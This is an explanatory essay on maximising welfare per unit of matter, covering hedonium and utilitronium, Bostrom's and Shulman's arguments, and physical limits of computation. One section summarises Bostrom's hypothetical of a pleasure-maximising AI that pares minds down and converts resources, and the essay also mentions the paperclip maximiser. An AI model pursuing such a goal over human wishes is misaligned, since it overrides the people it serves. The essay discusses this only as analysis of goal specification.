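# Maximising value per unit of matter, and whether human values allow it

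## What it means to maximise value per unit of matter

Maximising value per unit of matter means arranging matter and energy, in any way physics allows, so that each kilogram or joule produces as much good as possible. The relevant measure is welfare efficiency, the amount of welfare produced per unit of a stated resource. The benchmark is ordinary experience, meaning the average welfare of a typical present-day human life per unit of time. A human body uses roughly 100 watts, so a second of ordinary experience currently takes about 100 joules of food energy, not counting the energy used for farming, housing and transport. Several philosophers think that other arrangements of matter could produce enormously more welfare per joule, most plausibly by running minds on computers (digital minds, if such minds are possible). Others accept the physics but deny that the result would be worth having,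 and some doubt that anything could be worth that much.

### Welfare, totals and efficiency

Welfare, or well-being, is how well things go for a being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* ties the concept to what is non-instrumentally good for a person. This excludes wealth, which Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) treats as valuable only as a means to other things.

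Philosophers mostly sort theories of welfare as Derek Parfit did in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a larger classification but starts from his definitions. Hedonism holds that the best life for someone is the happiest one, so pleasure is what is good for a being and pain is what is bad for it. Preference-satisfaction theories (Parfit's "desire-fulfilment") hold that a life goes well to the extent that the being's desires over the whole life are fulfilled, whether or not the fulfilment feels like anything. Objective-list theories hold that certain things, perhaps knowledge or friendship, are good for a being whether or not it wants them.

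None of these theories settles how to compare outcomes that contain different numbers of beings. That requires an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than others. The total view is the axiology on which one outcome is better than another if and only if its sum of welfare is greater, regardless of who has the welfare, how many beings share it, or whether they are all alike. Classical utilitarianism adds a duty to bring about the greatest sum. Someone can accept the total view but reject that duty, for instance because they think rights limit what anyone may do to increase the sum.

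Now fix the resources. Suppose there are $R$ joules to spend and several possible designs, where design $i$ yields $e_i$ units of welfare per joule. Spending $r_i$ joules on each design gives

$$W = \sum_i e_i r_i, \qquad \sum_i r_i = R.$$

Moving a joule from a design that yields 2 units of welfare to one that yields 3 raises the total by 1. Such transfers keep increasing the total until every joule is in the most efficient design, at which point $W = e_{\max} R$. Doing the most good then means finding the design with the highest welfare efficiency and making copies of it.

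This step relies on efficiency staying the same at every scale, so that the billionth copy adds as much value as the first. Someone who thinks the billionth copy of a blissful mind adds less will reject this step and will usually prefer a mixture of designs.

The most efficient design need not be the most intense one either. If a feeling ten times as strong takes a hundred times as much energy, then a hundred joules can produce 100 units of welfare as mild feelings but only 10 as a single strong one. Trammell (2019) concludes in *The potatium shockwave* that if resource use is convex in intensity (each further step takes more than the last), robots sent out to maximise total pleasure in the universe would do best to produce a mix of mediocre experiences. A finite time horizon makes greater intensity more worthwhile, because spreading to more places brings diminishing returns.

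### From unused starlight to hedonium

The modern argument began with Bostrom (2003), who observed in *Astronomical Waste* that stars are burning through usable energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support worthwhile lives. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, to hold about $10^{13}$ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform $10^{42}$ operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps $10^{17}$ or fewer. That gives $10^{25}$ simulated minds per star and $10^{38}$ across the supercluster, so each century of delay in colonising it forgoes about $10^{38}$ human lives, or $10^{29}$ a second. For readers sceptical of digital minds, he repeated the calculation with biological humans, at $10^{10}$ per star, and still found a loss of over ten trillion lives a second.

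Together, the two versions imply a large gain in welfare efficiency, although that was not Bostrom's main concern. One star supports $10^{15}$ times as many people in the digital version, and he stipulated that their experiences would be indistinguishable from typical human ones. The whole factor therefore comes from supporting more ordinary lives with the same star, not from making anyone happier than people are now. Its inputs are uncertain. The $10^{42}$ figure comes from an unpublished manuscript on star-powered computers and presupposes advanced nanotechnology, the $10^{10}$ figure is an assumed round number, and a simulated brain might not feel what a living one does.

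Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so on the total view, cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point is worth more than avoiding a delay of 10 million years. He also thought that the waste should trouble people who are not hedonists. Someone who counts relationships, character or beauty as part of welfare reaches the same conclusion, provided that a person's welfare does not count for less because many others are also doing well or because it lies in the future. He allowed both conditions to be relaxed somewhat. For example, diversity might be part of the good and become harder to increase as the population grows, but the conclusion still holds if some other significant component keeps adding up.

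Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, wrote that biological life appears to generate pleasure and pain "at a very low density relative to long-term technological possibilities". Like Bostrom, he noted that the Sun puts out orders of magnitude more energy than goes into life on Earth, and that the share powering animals' nervous systems is smaller still. He added that very efficient computers could run emulations of those nervous systems using much less energy, and that one could then strip the software down to whatever features produce the most pleasure or pain. That last step goes beyond *Astronomical Waste* because it raises the welfare in each computation, not just the number of computations.

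### The words for optimised matter

In his post, Shulman called computronium optimised to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy "hedonium", from "hedonistic", and computronium optimised to produce the most pain per unit of energy "dolorium", from "dolorous". He guessed that the two would be equally energy-efficient, which people who prioritise reducing suffering have disputed. EA Forum's *Hedonium* credits him with introducing the word "hedonium".

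The idea had an older name, "orgasmium", which contributors to the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, were already debating in January 2011. *Hedonium*, a page of quotations on the concept, includes a much earlier forerunner, the economist F. Y. Edgeworth. In 1881 he imagined a social science in which souls realise "the maximum energy of pleasure", much as particles in physics obey a maximum principle. He meant this as an analogy with mechanics and did not propose rearranging matter.

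The same page quotes Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* on what an AI with hedonism as its final goal might do. The AI might simulate little more than reward circuitry, leaving out memory, perception and language wherever they are not essential to pleasure. Hedonium of this kind would be nothing like a city of very happy people.

Computronium is matter arranged to compute as efficiently as physics allows. The word comes from Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early 1990s, where it meant a kind of programmable matter for modelling physical systems. Leitl (1998) answered a mailing-list question about the word's origin by quoting Margolus's *Crystalline Computation*. Margolus expected the most powerful general-purpose computers of the distant future to be crystal-like arrays of identical elements, with irregularity only in the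 program. If the elements were the size of molecules, a small chunk would outperform all the computers of 1998 combined.

Utilitronium is the general term for matter optimised for whatever a given set of values counts as good. The word dates from at least June 2010, when a contributor created an entry for it on the wiki of LessWrong (2010) and noted that it was hard to find outside the site's comments. Early versions of the entry already contained the standard example of a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and for which utilitronium is therefore paperclips. For a classical utilitarian, utilitronium is probably hedonium, which is computronium running minds in the highest pleasure a mind can have.

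Utilitronium need not be conscious, then, and a kilogram of it can be perfect by one set of values and worthless by another. Preference satisfaction is another possible measure of value, and it may take a lot of resources to achieve. A commenter under Shulman's post argued that if artificial minds have goals about the outside universe and true information about it, satisfying them takes as many resources as arranging the universe the way they want. A hedonist's machine avoids this requirement because the pleasure is all inside the hardware. Alignment Forum's *Utilitronium* adds that for more complex values than these, no uniform arrangement of matter is optimal, so a person with such values could not find the best cubic centimetre and repeat it.

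### Per joule, per kilogram, per computation or per second

Shulman left open whether to count "hedons per joule" or "hedons per computation", a hedon being a unit of pleasure. The choice can reverse a ranking. Take two invented machines, each running one happy mind:

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 40 kg | 1 kg |
| Power | 1,000 W | 10 W |
| Computations per second | $10^{18}$ | $10^{17}$ |
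| Welfare per second | 1,000 | 50 |
| Welfare per second, per kilogram | 25 | 50 |
| Welfare per joule | 1 | 5 |
| Welfare per $10^{18}$ computations | 1,000 | 500 |

A does better per second and per computation, while B does better per kilogram and per joule. The right denominator is whichever resource runs out first. A civilisation with 1,000 watts and plenty of matter could run a hundred copies of B and get 5,000 units a second, while running A would produce 1,000. Somebody who can rent $10^{18}$ computations per second, and doesn't pay for the electricity, should run A. Running a mind uses up energy but not matter, so welfare per kilogram is a rate, and the lifetime total depends on how long the power lasts.

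Computations are the hardest of the four units to measure. Gildert pointed out in *Why “Computronium” is really “Unobtanium”* that computing power has no measure independent of the task. A chip with a thousand parallel cores is excellent at updating a thousand unrelated pixels, but it can use only one core to solve a recursive equation, where each step needs the previous step's result. Gildert concluded that no single arrangement of matter is best for every job. For hedonium the job is producing pleasure, and nobody yet knows which computations, if any, do that.

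Welfare per unit of resource is also easily confused with welfare per being. Alignment Forum's *Super-beneficiaries* defines a super-beneficiary as a being "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources", whereas *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, uses the term for an individual whose capacity for welfare vastly exceeds a human's. According to the survey, a digital mind might qualify by having more intense experiences, having more of them per unit of clock time, or running on more hardware. More hardware can increase a mind's capacity for welfare without necessarily increasing welfare per kilogram. Similarly, a mind that runs a thousand times faster on a thousand times the power produces no more welfare per joule.

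Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, discussed the large collective benefits that mass-produced digital minds might enjoy. A commentary on that paper, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objected that it conflated one being who outweighs a human with a crowd of cheaply produced beings who do so jointly. The difference has no importance in itself on the total view, but it may matter a good deal to someone who thinks about claims and fairness between individuals.

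### What "human values rule it out" could mean

Suppose some arrangement of matter has a million times the welfare efficiency of a human life. A critic who says that human values rule out the gain might mean that people could not value anything that highly, that people would not choose the arrangement, or that it would be wrong to impose it on them. These claims need different evidence, and any of them could be true without the others.

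Perhaps people could not value anything that highly because human values level off, so that past some point extra resources bring almost nothing a human would recognise as better. Bostrom considered a version of this for a single person. Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money, which suggests that the value of extra resources to an individual falls quickly. But Gates has a human brain and lifespan, and technology that extended both might open new ways of turning resources into well-being. Bostrom saw no clear reason why the value of longer life and greater mental powers must drop off sharply. The Gates case is weak evidence about minds built to maximise value, and there is no direct evidence about such minds.

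Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, wrote that the prospect of utilitronium "leaves almost everyone cold", partly because people expect to lose themselves in it. Intuitively, the undifferentiated bliss that replaced a person would not be that person. Raising someone's hedonic set-point (the level of mood to which they tend to return) seems to preserve most of their values and memories, and Pearce finds that this appeals to at least some people. His "almost everyone" is a believable impression, not a survey result. But people's refusal to become utilitronium is a fact about their motives, and it is poor evidence that utilitronium has little value. Someone may decline to be replaced by a happier stranger and still agree that the stranger's life would go better than their own. They might also be willing to have some utilitronium made elsewhere, out of other matter.

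Someone can object to imposing maximisation on people while granting that it would raise total value. This objection came up in an argument about negative utilitarianism, the view that morality is about reducing suffering. The philosopher Toby Ord had written that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world. Pearce replied in *Social Media Unsorted Postings* that a thoroughgoing classical utilitarian has to convert your matter and energy into utilitronium, erasing you, your memories and human civilisation. Most people would call that monstrous, however happy the result. But the objection is to a duty to maximise, so someone can share it and still accept the total view as an account of which outcomes are better. The objection is strongest for human bodies and homes, and much weaker for the light of stars that nobody lives near, where a maximiser would displace no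 one, although people might still claim a say in how that light is used.

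## How much computation a kilogram or a joule can support

If minds can run on computers, the welfare that a kilogram or a joule can produce depends partly on how much computing it can support. Physicists have worked out limits on the energy needed to erase information, the speed of computing, and how much memory fits in a given space. The limits on speed and memory are so high that they hardly constrain anything. The energy limit is much tighter, but on moderately optimistic assumptions a computer drawing as much power as one human brain could do the work of several hundred brains.

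### The human baseline

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the brain's power use as about 20 watts and its mass as roughly 1.5 kilograms. A typical body weighs about 70 kilograms and uses about 100 watts, since a diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day supplies 8.4 million joules, or 97 joules a second. People use far more energy outside their bodies. Humanity consumes roughly $6 \times 10^{20}$ joules of primary energy a year, or about 2,400 watts for each of 8 billion people.

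A second of ordinary experience takes 20 joules if one counts only the brain, 100 if one counts the body, and 2,400 if one counts the whole economy. The comparisons below start with the brain because its figure is the hardest for a computer to beat. Counting the body instead multiplies the computer's advantage by 5, and counting the economy multiplies it by 120, although the computer's total should then include the energy for its own factories and cooling.

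Carlsmith also estimated how much computing would be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks. He counted floating point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. The brain has perhaps $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 signals per second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than $10^{21}$ would be needed. Bostrom's figure in *Astronomical Waste*, $10^{17}$, is at the top of the $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ range.

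These are rough estimates, and Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts, found no consensus among them. Counting components can greatly overestimate computation. Someone who didn't understand a V100 graphics chip and counted one operation per transistor per clock tick would estimate $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations per second, but the chip does about $10^{14}$. The range could also be too low. One neural network trained to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron needs about $10^{10}$ operations per second, and at that rate $10^{11}$ neurons would need $10^{21}$. The estimate also covers only what a brain can do, and a computer that matched it might not have as much experience.

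### What it costs to erase a bit

Landauer's principle, which Rolf Landauer published in 1961, sets a minimum energy cost for erasing information. Take a memory cell that holds a 0 or a 1, and reset it to 0. Two possible states have become one. But the underlying laws of physics are one-to-one, so two different states of the world can't evolve into the same state. The difference between "it was 0" and "it was 1" must survive somewhere, and in practice it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules. That raises the entropy of the surroundings by at least $k_B \ln 2$, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. Adding this much entropy to surroundings at temperature $T$ takes heat of at least

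$$E = k_B T \ln 2.$$

At 300 K, about room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. Twenty watts can therefore power at most $7 \times 10^{21}$ erasures a second.

The physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that only operations that lose information must dissipate this much energy. John von Neumann had speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must do so. An AND gate loses information because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A NOT gate loses none, because anyone who knows the output can work out the input.

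*Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (2026) cites a 2012 paper in *Nature* that reported verifying Landauer's principle experimentally. However, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel cautioned that the literature contains some dispute about the limit and that whether its assumptions hold in the real world is a subtle question. He added that in rare environments another conserved quantity, such as angular momentum, can be expended instead of energy.

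### How fast a kilogram can compute, and how much it can store

The speed limit comes from quantum mechanics. Norman Margolus, whose work with Toffoli gave computronium its name, proved with Lev Levitin that a system with average energy $E$ (measured from its lowest possible energy) takes at least $\pi\hbar/2E$ seconds to reach a state perfectly distinguishable from its present one, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so a computer can perform at most

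$$\frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}$$

operations per second. Unlike Landauer's limit, this one concerns energy that the computer contains, which it need not use up. Splitting the work among many processors does not help either, because each of $N$ processors gets $E/N$ of the energy and runs at $1/N$ of the speed.

Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in the 1960s, starting from the minimum energy needed to communicate a bit. The limit is usually written as $mc^2/h$. For a kilogram, this is about $1.4 \times 10^{50}$ bits per second, a quarter of the Margolus-Levitin figure. Lloyd notes that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

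For memory, Jacob Bekenstein found that the entropy of a system of radius $R$ and energy $E$ cannot exceed $2\pi k_B R E/\hbar c$. Each bit of memory needs $k_B \ln 2$ of entropy, so the system can store at most

$$I = \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

bits. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this works out at about $10^{42}$.

Lloyd put these ideas together for an "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre. Converting all its mass to energy gives $E = mc^2 = 9 \times 10^{16}$ joules, so it could perform $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second. To estimate its memory, he treated the litre as full of radiation with that much energy, which gave about $2 \times 10^{31}$ bits, far below Bekenstein's ceiling. The computer would reach the ceiling only as a black hole, but the ceiling shrinks with the radius, so its memory would then be $4 \times 10^{16}$ bits.

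Lloyd's figure is an upper bound because he considered only the limits set by the laws of physics and assumed complete control over every particle. He didn't say how to build the machine, and warned that nobody may ever reach the limits. The ultimate laptop's memory is a plasma at about a billion degrees, which he compared to a thermonuclear explosion. To avoid overheating, the laptop could make no more than about one error in $10^{10}$ operations, and clearing errors at that rate would take $4 \times 10^{26}$ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravitational effects lower the bound by three orders of magnitude for highly parallel computing and nine for serial computing, where each step must follow the one before.

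Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is more useful. If most of the $10^{25}$ atomic nuclei in a kilogram stored one bit each, and natural electromagnetic interactions flipped each bit $10^{15}$ times a second, the kilogram would perform $10^{40}$ operations per second. That is $10^{25}$ times Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. But if every operation erased one bit at 300 K, the kilogram would give off $3 \times 10^{19}$ watts of heat, over a million times humanity's present power use. It would therefore run out of power or melt long before it reached that rate.

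### How many brains could run on the power of one

Energy is thus the resource to count. Suppose each operation erases 10,000 bits. Twenty watts at 300 K then supports

$$\frac{7 \times 10^{21}}{10^4} = 7 \times 10^{17}$$

operations per second. Dividing by Carlsmith's $10^{15}$ gives about 700 brain-equivalents, a brain-equivalent being enough computing to match one brain's performance. His range moves the answer a long way:

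| Operations per second to match a brain | Brain-equivalents on 20 W at 300 K | Brain-equivalents on 20 W at 3 K |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | 70,000 | 7,000,000 |
| $10^{15}$ | 700 | 70,000 |
| $10^{17}$ | 7 | 700 |

If the requirement were $10^{21}$, which Carlsmith thought likely to be enough, the computer could support less than a thousandth of a brain, and biology would be more efficient.

The figure of 10,000 erasures per operation is an assumption, and estimates vary. Carlsmith calculated that with current designs for digital multipliers, 20 watts at the Landauer limit would allow about $10^{19}$ operations per second, which implies roughly 700 erasures per operation and 10,000 brain-equivalents. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, an online post, puts the minimum for multiplying two 8-bit numbers at 16 erasures, which would allow over 400,000 brain-equivalents.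 The post was a reply to the claim that an equivalent multiplication in analog form, as in the brain, needs about 6,000 electronvolts, in which case 20 watts would support only about 20 brain-equivalents. The post is right that Landauer's principle doesn't require analog arithmetic. But 16 erasures covers only the two numbers being multiplied, with nothing for reliability or moving data, so 10,000 erasures per operation seems reasonable for a real machine.

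Running near 3 K would multiply every figure by 100, since the energy needed for an erasure is proportional to temperature. This works only in surroundings that are already cold. A refrigerator moving heat from 3 K to a room at 300 K needs at least 99 joules of work for each joule it removes, which cancels the whole gain. In deep space the background radiation is at 2.7 K, so a machine could radiate its heat away directly. But a surface at 3 K radiates only slightly more than it absorbs from the background, so shedding 20 watts would take about 14 square kilometres of surface, compared with about a twentieth of a square metre at 300 K. The cold machine would therefore do more computation per joule but probably much less per kilogram.

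### How close present chips come

Real chips are much less efficient than this. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a central estimate of $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ 4-bit operations per joule for CMOS, the technology in nearly all current processors, if engineers optimised it fully for energy. That is about 200 times better than the processors of the time. If each 4-bit operation counts as one of Carlsmith's operations, a chip that efficient would run about 90 brain-equivalents on 20 watts, and a 2023 chip would run about half of one.

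Computers use far more energy than Landauer's limit for several reasons. To store a bit reliably, a transistor needs tens or hundreds of times the minimum energy, and a single operation switches at least 30 transistors. Moving data also takes energy. In the typical figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation uses about 150 femtojoules ($1.5 \times 10^{-13}$ joules), moving one bit across a chip uses 600, and fetching one bit from main memory uses about 5,000. Even at the CMOS ceiling, an operation uses as much energy as 74,000 erasures at Landauer's limit, so the example above assumes technology about seven times as efficient as CMOS can be.

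Ho and colleagues cite a finding that the energy efficiency of graphics processors doubled about every 2.7 years. If that rate has continued, chips in 2026 are about twice as efficient as those of 2023, and efficiency would reach the ceiling in the mid-2040s.

### Computing without erasing

Reversible computing can avoid Landauer's limit. Its logic gates map each input to a different output, so they lose no information and have no minimum energy requirement. The Toffoli gate, for instance, takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits. Toffoli gates alone can carry out any logical calculation.

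In 1973 Charles Bennett showed how to make any computation reversible. The computer keeps every intermediate result, copies the final answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards. The backward run returns the working memory to its original state, so there is nothing to erase. The method still requires setting up the inputs and supplying blank memory for the answer, and it takes extra steps and storage.

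The electronics have to be gentle too. An ordinary gate charges a wire by connecting it abruptly to the full voltage, and wastes a fixed amount of energy each time. As *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) sets out, raising the voltage gradually over a time $\tau$ changes the loss to

$$E_{\text{gradual}} = \frac{2RC}{\tau} E_{\text{abrupt}},$$

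where $R$ is the resistance, $C$ is the capacitance, and $\tau$ is much longer than $RC$. If $\tau$ is 200 times $RC$, the loss is 1% of the usual amount. Engineers call this adiabatic switching. Running at half the speed halves the energy of each operation and cuts power to a quarter, so two slow chips can do the work of one fast chip for half the power. Hannah Earley, co-founder of the British start-up Vaire, made this point to FirstPrinciples. The price is twice as many chips, which is again a gain per joule and a loss per kilogram.

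If a reversible computer had to erase only one bit in every thousand operations, 20 watts at 300 K would cover $7 \times 10^{24}$ operations per second, or seven billion brain-equivalents on Carlsmith's central estimate. This helps explain why people interested in the far future care about reversible computing, but it is a poor forecast because it counts only the energy used for erasure and leaves out two other constraints.

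Errors are the first. Heat and quantum effects occasionally flip a bit, and correcting it means getting rid of the unwanted information, at $k_B T \ln 2$ per error. The other cost is a kind of friction, which falls as the computer slows down. Slower computing leaves more time for errors to build up, though, so there is a best speed, as Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, point out. If friction costs $a/t$ per operation when each operation takes time $t$, and errors cost $bt$, the total is

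$$\frac{a}{t} + bt,$$

which is smallest at $t = \sqrt{a/b}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{ab}$. Slowing down further makes things worse. To get below this cost, engineers have to reduce the friction or the error rate itself, and whatever heat is left must still escape through the machine's surface.

Nobody knows how far energy loss in reversible computing can be reduced. Michael Frank, a leading researcher in the field, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020) that he knew of no fundamental limit on the trade-off between speed and energy loss, but that there might be one. He thought the transition to reversible computing might take decades even after the fundamental problems were solved. He estimated that total spending on the field was tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional computing.

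### Reversible hardware in 2025 and 2026

*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) reports that about a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips. The best-known recent effort is Vaire's. The company claimed that its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations, but no one had independently verified this when Kahn (2025) reported it in *Fortune* in May 2025. *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, in Science News, reports that a later test of Vaire's Ice River chip, on which Frank worked, found that it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation.

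Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for an adding circuit and 1.77 for a bank of capacitors. If these are ratios of ordinary to actual energy use, the first means a saving of 29%, which matches the Science News figure. Earley told eeNews Europe that the chip's logic consisted of shift registers and adders, kept simple because most of the effort went into the resonator that recycles the energy. In *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, Peddie describes the early silicon as a proof of concept, not a commercial product.

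A saving of 30% is small compared with the factor of 200 that Ho and colleagues think conventional chips could still gain, but it shows that a working chip can recover more energy than the recovery equipment uses. It is little evidence about Landauer's limit, which is still many orders of magnitude away. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for designing reversible circuits, notes that when an adiabatic gate erases a bit, it loses the full energy of an ordinary switching event, not the tiny Landauer minimum. Designers therefore have to avoid almost all erasures, which requires extra wires and extra steps to undo intermediate results. The same paper concludes that the technology suits highly repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy. Running many copies of one optimised mind would presumably be that kind of job.

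### Whether to wait for a colder universe

Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling as it expands, so a civilisation might get more computation from its energy by saving it for later. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) proposed this as a reason why we see no aliens in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. Advanced civilisations may have claimed their territory and then gone dormant until the universe is colder. They called this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

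The background radiation will keep cooling for about 1.4 trillion years, until it reaches a minimum of about $2.7 \times 10^{-30}$ K set by the accelerating expansion of space. That is $10^{30}$ times colder than now, so in principle a joule could power $10^{30}$ times as many bit erasures. Sandberg and colleagues calculated that the mass-energy of the Earth could then power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today.

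They expected a smaller gain in practice, because a computer warms itself. For a machine of fixed size that is much warmer than its surroundings, temperature rises with the fourth root of power. Doubling the power therefore yields less than twice as many erasures per second, and a fixed store of energy supports more erasures if the civilisation uses it more slowly. Close to the temperature floor, though, shedding the heat from a single erasure would take $10^{17}$ years. They considered $10^{-8}$ K more realistic, a temperature the universe will reach in about 270 billion years. A civilisation the size of a galactic supercluster could then run on the output of one large power station and eventually perform $10^{93}$ erasures, provided its matter lasted for some $10^{44}$ years. If protons decay after $10^{33}$ years and the civilisation has to use all its energy before then, the total is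 about $10^{80}$.

A message would take 326 million years to cross such a civilisation. Sandberg and colleagues observe that the delay matters less if the goal is something like producing happiness locally, since the parts do not need to communicate. Hedonium would suit these conditions better than a society whose members want to talk to one another.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel replied that Sandberg and colleagues had counted the wrong resource. Erasing a bit moves entropy from the memory into something else, so a civilisation uses up negentropy, the difference between the entropy a system has and the most it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, at any time and at any background temperature. Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that the entropy must go into the background radiation, and so had implicitly treated their energy store as something that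 can supply work but cannot absorb entropy.

With real stores, such as a hot body and a cold one, waiting for the background radiation to cool gains nothing. An ideal heat engine running between the two bodies can power a device that pumps entropy out of the memory and into the colder body, until the bodies reach the same temperature. The background radiation plays no part in this. The universe today is full of such temperature differences, and a civilisation can use them now without giving up any later reward.

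Waiting does help once a civilisation has used up every difference within its own matter, and has only the gap between that matter and the sky left to exploit. Bennett and colleagues show that a store with constant heat capacity $C$ and temperature $T_R$, facing a sky at temperature $T$, can then pay for

$$N = \frac{C}{k_B \ln 2}\left(\frac{T_R}{T} - 1 - \ln\frac{T_R}{T}\right)$$

erasures. With the store at 300 K and the sky at 3 K, the bracket is about 94. If the civilisation waits until the sky is at 0.03 K, it is about 9,990. One that spends the difference at 3 K and then keeps drawing on each tiny new difference as the sky cools gets almost nothing beyond the original 94, because its store cools along with the sky.

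The reply convincingly shows that the multiplier of $10^{30}$ is no reason to leave usable energy alone today. Bostrom's concern about unused starlight still holds, since a star that shines into empty space adds entropy to the background while the background is still warm. Bennett and colleagues went further and argued that the cooling sky gives a civilisation an extra reason to take control of as much matter as it can, even inert matter, because it can use that matter to wall off some of today's radiation and exploit the temperature difference later. They were less sure about the far future, because their model leaves out the limits of insulation and the thinning of the radiation as space expands. They said it was unclear whether waiting would still be worthwhile in a more realistic model.

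## The case that optimised minds would far exceed human experience

People who expect optimised minds to far exceed human experience think a designer could use more efficient hardware, leave out the parts of a mind that add nothing to its welfare, and make the rest much happier than people usually are. These gains multiply, so if each were a factor of 100, the same amount of energy would produce a million times as much welfare.

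### Shulman's argument

Shulman addressed *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* to hedonistic utilitarians who want to estimate how much pleasure, net of pain, the future will hold. His argument begins with energy. The Sun puts out almost $4 \times 10^{26}$ watts, while eight billion human bodies at 100 watts each use $8 \times 10^{11}$. In principle, all that sunlight could power nearly 500 trillion times as many bodies. Total welfare would rise enormously, but welfare efficiency, the amount of welfare produced per joule, would stay the same.

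The civilisation can produce pleasure more efficiently by emulating nervous systems on hardware that uses fewer resources, and then by stripping the software down to whatever produces pleasure. Stripping could save a lot of computation because an emulation copies everything the nervous system does, including controlling balance. Shulman proposed it only for "particular accounts" of why pleasure and pain matter, and someone who values pleasure only as part of a full life has no reason to do it.

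He concluded that human and animal life, on Earth or on any planet made habitable, would be negligible in the total. A simple calculation supports this even without any gain in efficiency. If a civilisation used 1% of one star's output to run minds that need 100 watts each, as human bodies do, it could support about $4 \times 10^{22}$ minds. Today's eight billion people would then contribute less than one part in four trillion of the total. Hedonium would shrink that share further, and Shulman thought that even computronium built for other purposes would matter orders of magnitude less than hedonium. Human lives would be negligible only as a share of the total, and each would still count for as much as it does now.

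With everything else so small, Shulman approximated the net pleasure from colonising the galaxy as

$$H Q_H - D Q_D,$$

where $Q_H$ and $Q_D$ are the expected amounts of energy spent on hedonium and on its painful counterpart, dolorium, and $H$ and $D$ are the pleasure and pain that each yields per joule. He thought that quite weak benevolence might be enough to make $Q_H$ the larger quantity, as might a few hedonists who chose to turn themselves into hedonium. A commenter replied that if colonisation is an open competition, the winners will be whoever spends their resources on reproducing, so very little hedonium may ever exist. That is a good reason to expect a small $Q_H$, but it has no bearing on $H$, the pleasure that a joule could produce if someone did decide to build hedonium.

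### What a pleasure-maximising AI might leave out

In a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, reproduced in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, the hedonistic AI drops faculties such as memory and language, then looks for ways to run what is left with fewer resources. It might simulate the reward circuitry coarsely, ignoring what happens inside individual neurons. It might store the results of common calculations in a table instead of repeating them. Or it might let many minds share most of their machinery.

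Bostrom used the goal of maximising pleasure to show how hard it is to put a goal into code. The AI needs a test for whether a physical process produces pleasure, and that test may be wrong. If pleasure requires a little short-term memory but the test checks only for reward circuits, the AI would delete the memory to save energy and fill the universe with computations that feel nothing and have no value. Even if the test were right, Bostrom was unsure how desirable the result would be.

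Each shortcut is therefore a gamble on a theory of consciousness. If stripping cuts the computing per mind by a factor $s$, and the stripped mind has a probability $p$ of still feeling its pleasure, the expected pleasure from a given amount of computing is multiplied by $ps$. Cutting the computing to a thousandth with a 10% chance of success multiplies expected pleasure by 100, so a total utilitarian who maximises expected value would accept the gamble. But identical copies succeed or fail together, so there is a 90% chance that the whole project produces no pleasure. A more cautious builder could divide the energy among several designs, giving up some expected value for better odds of producing some pleasure.

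### The utility monster

In 1974, long before anyone wrote about hedonium, the philosopher Robert Nozick used a similar possibility as an objection to utilitarianism. He imagined "utility monsters", beings who gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarianism seems to require everyone else to give up everything to such a monster, which Nozick thought plainly unacceptable.

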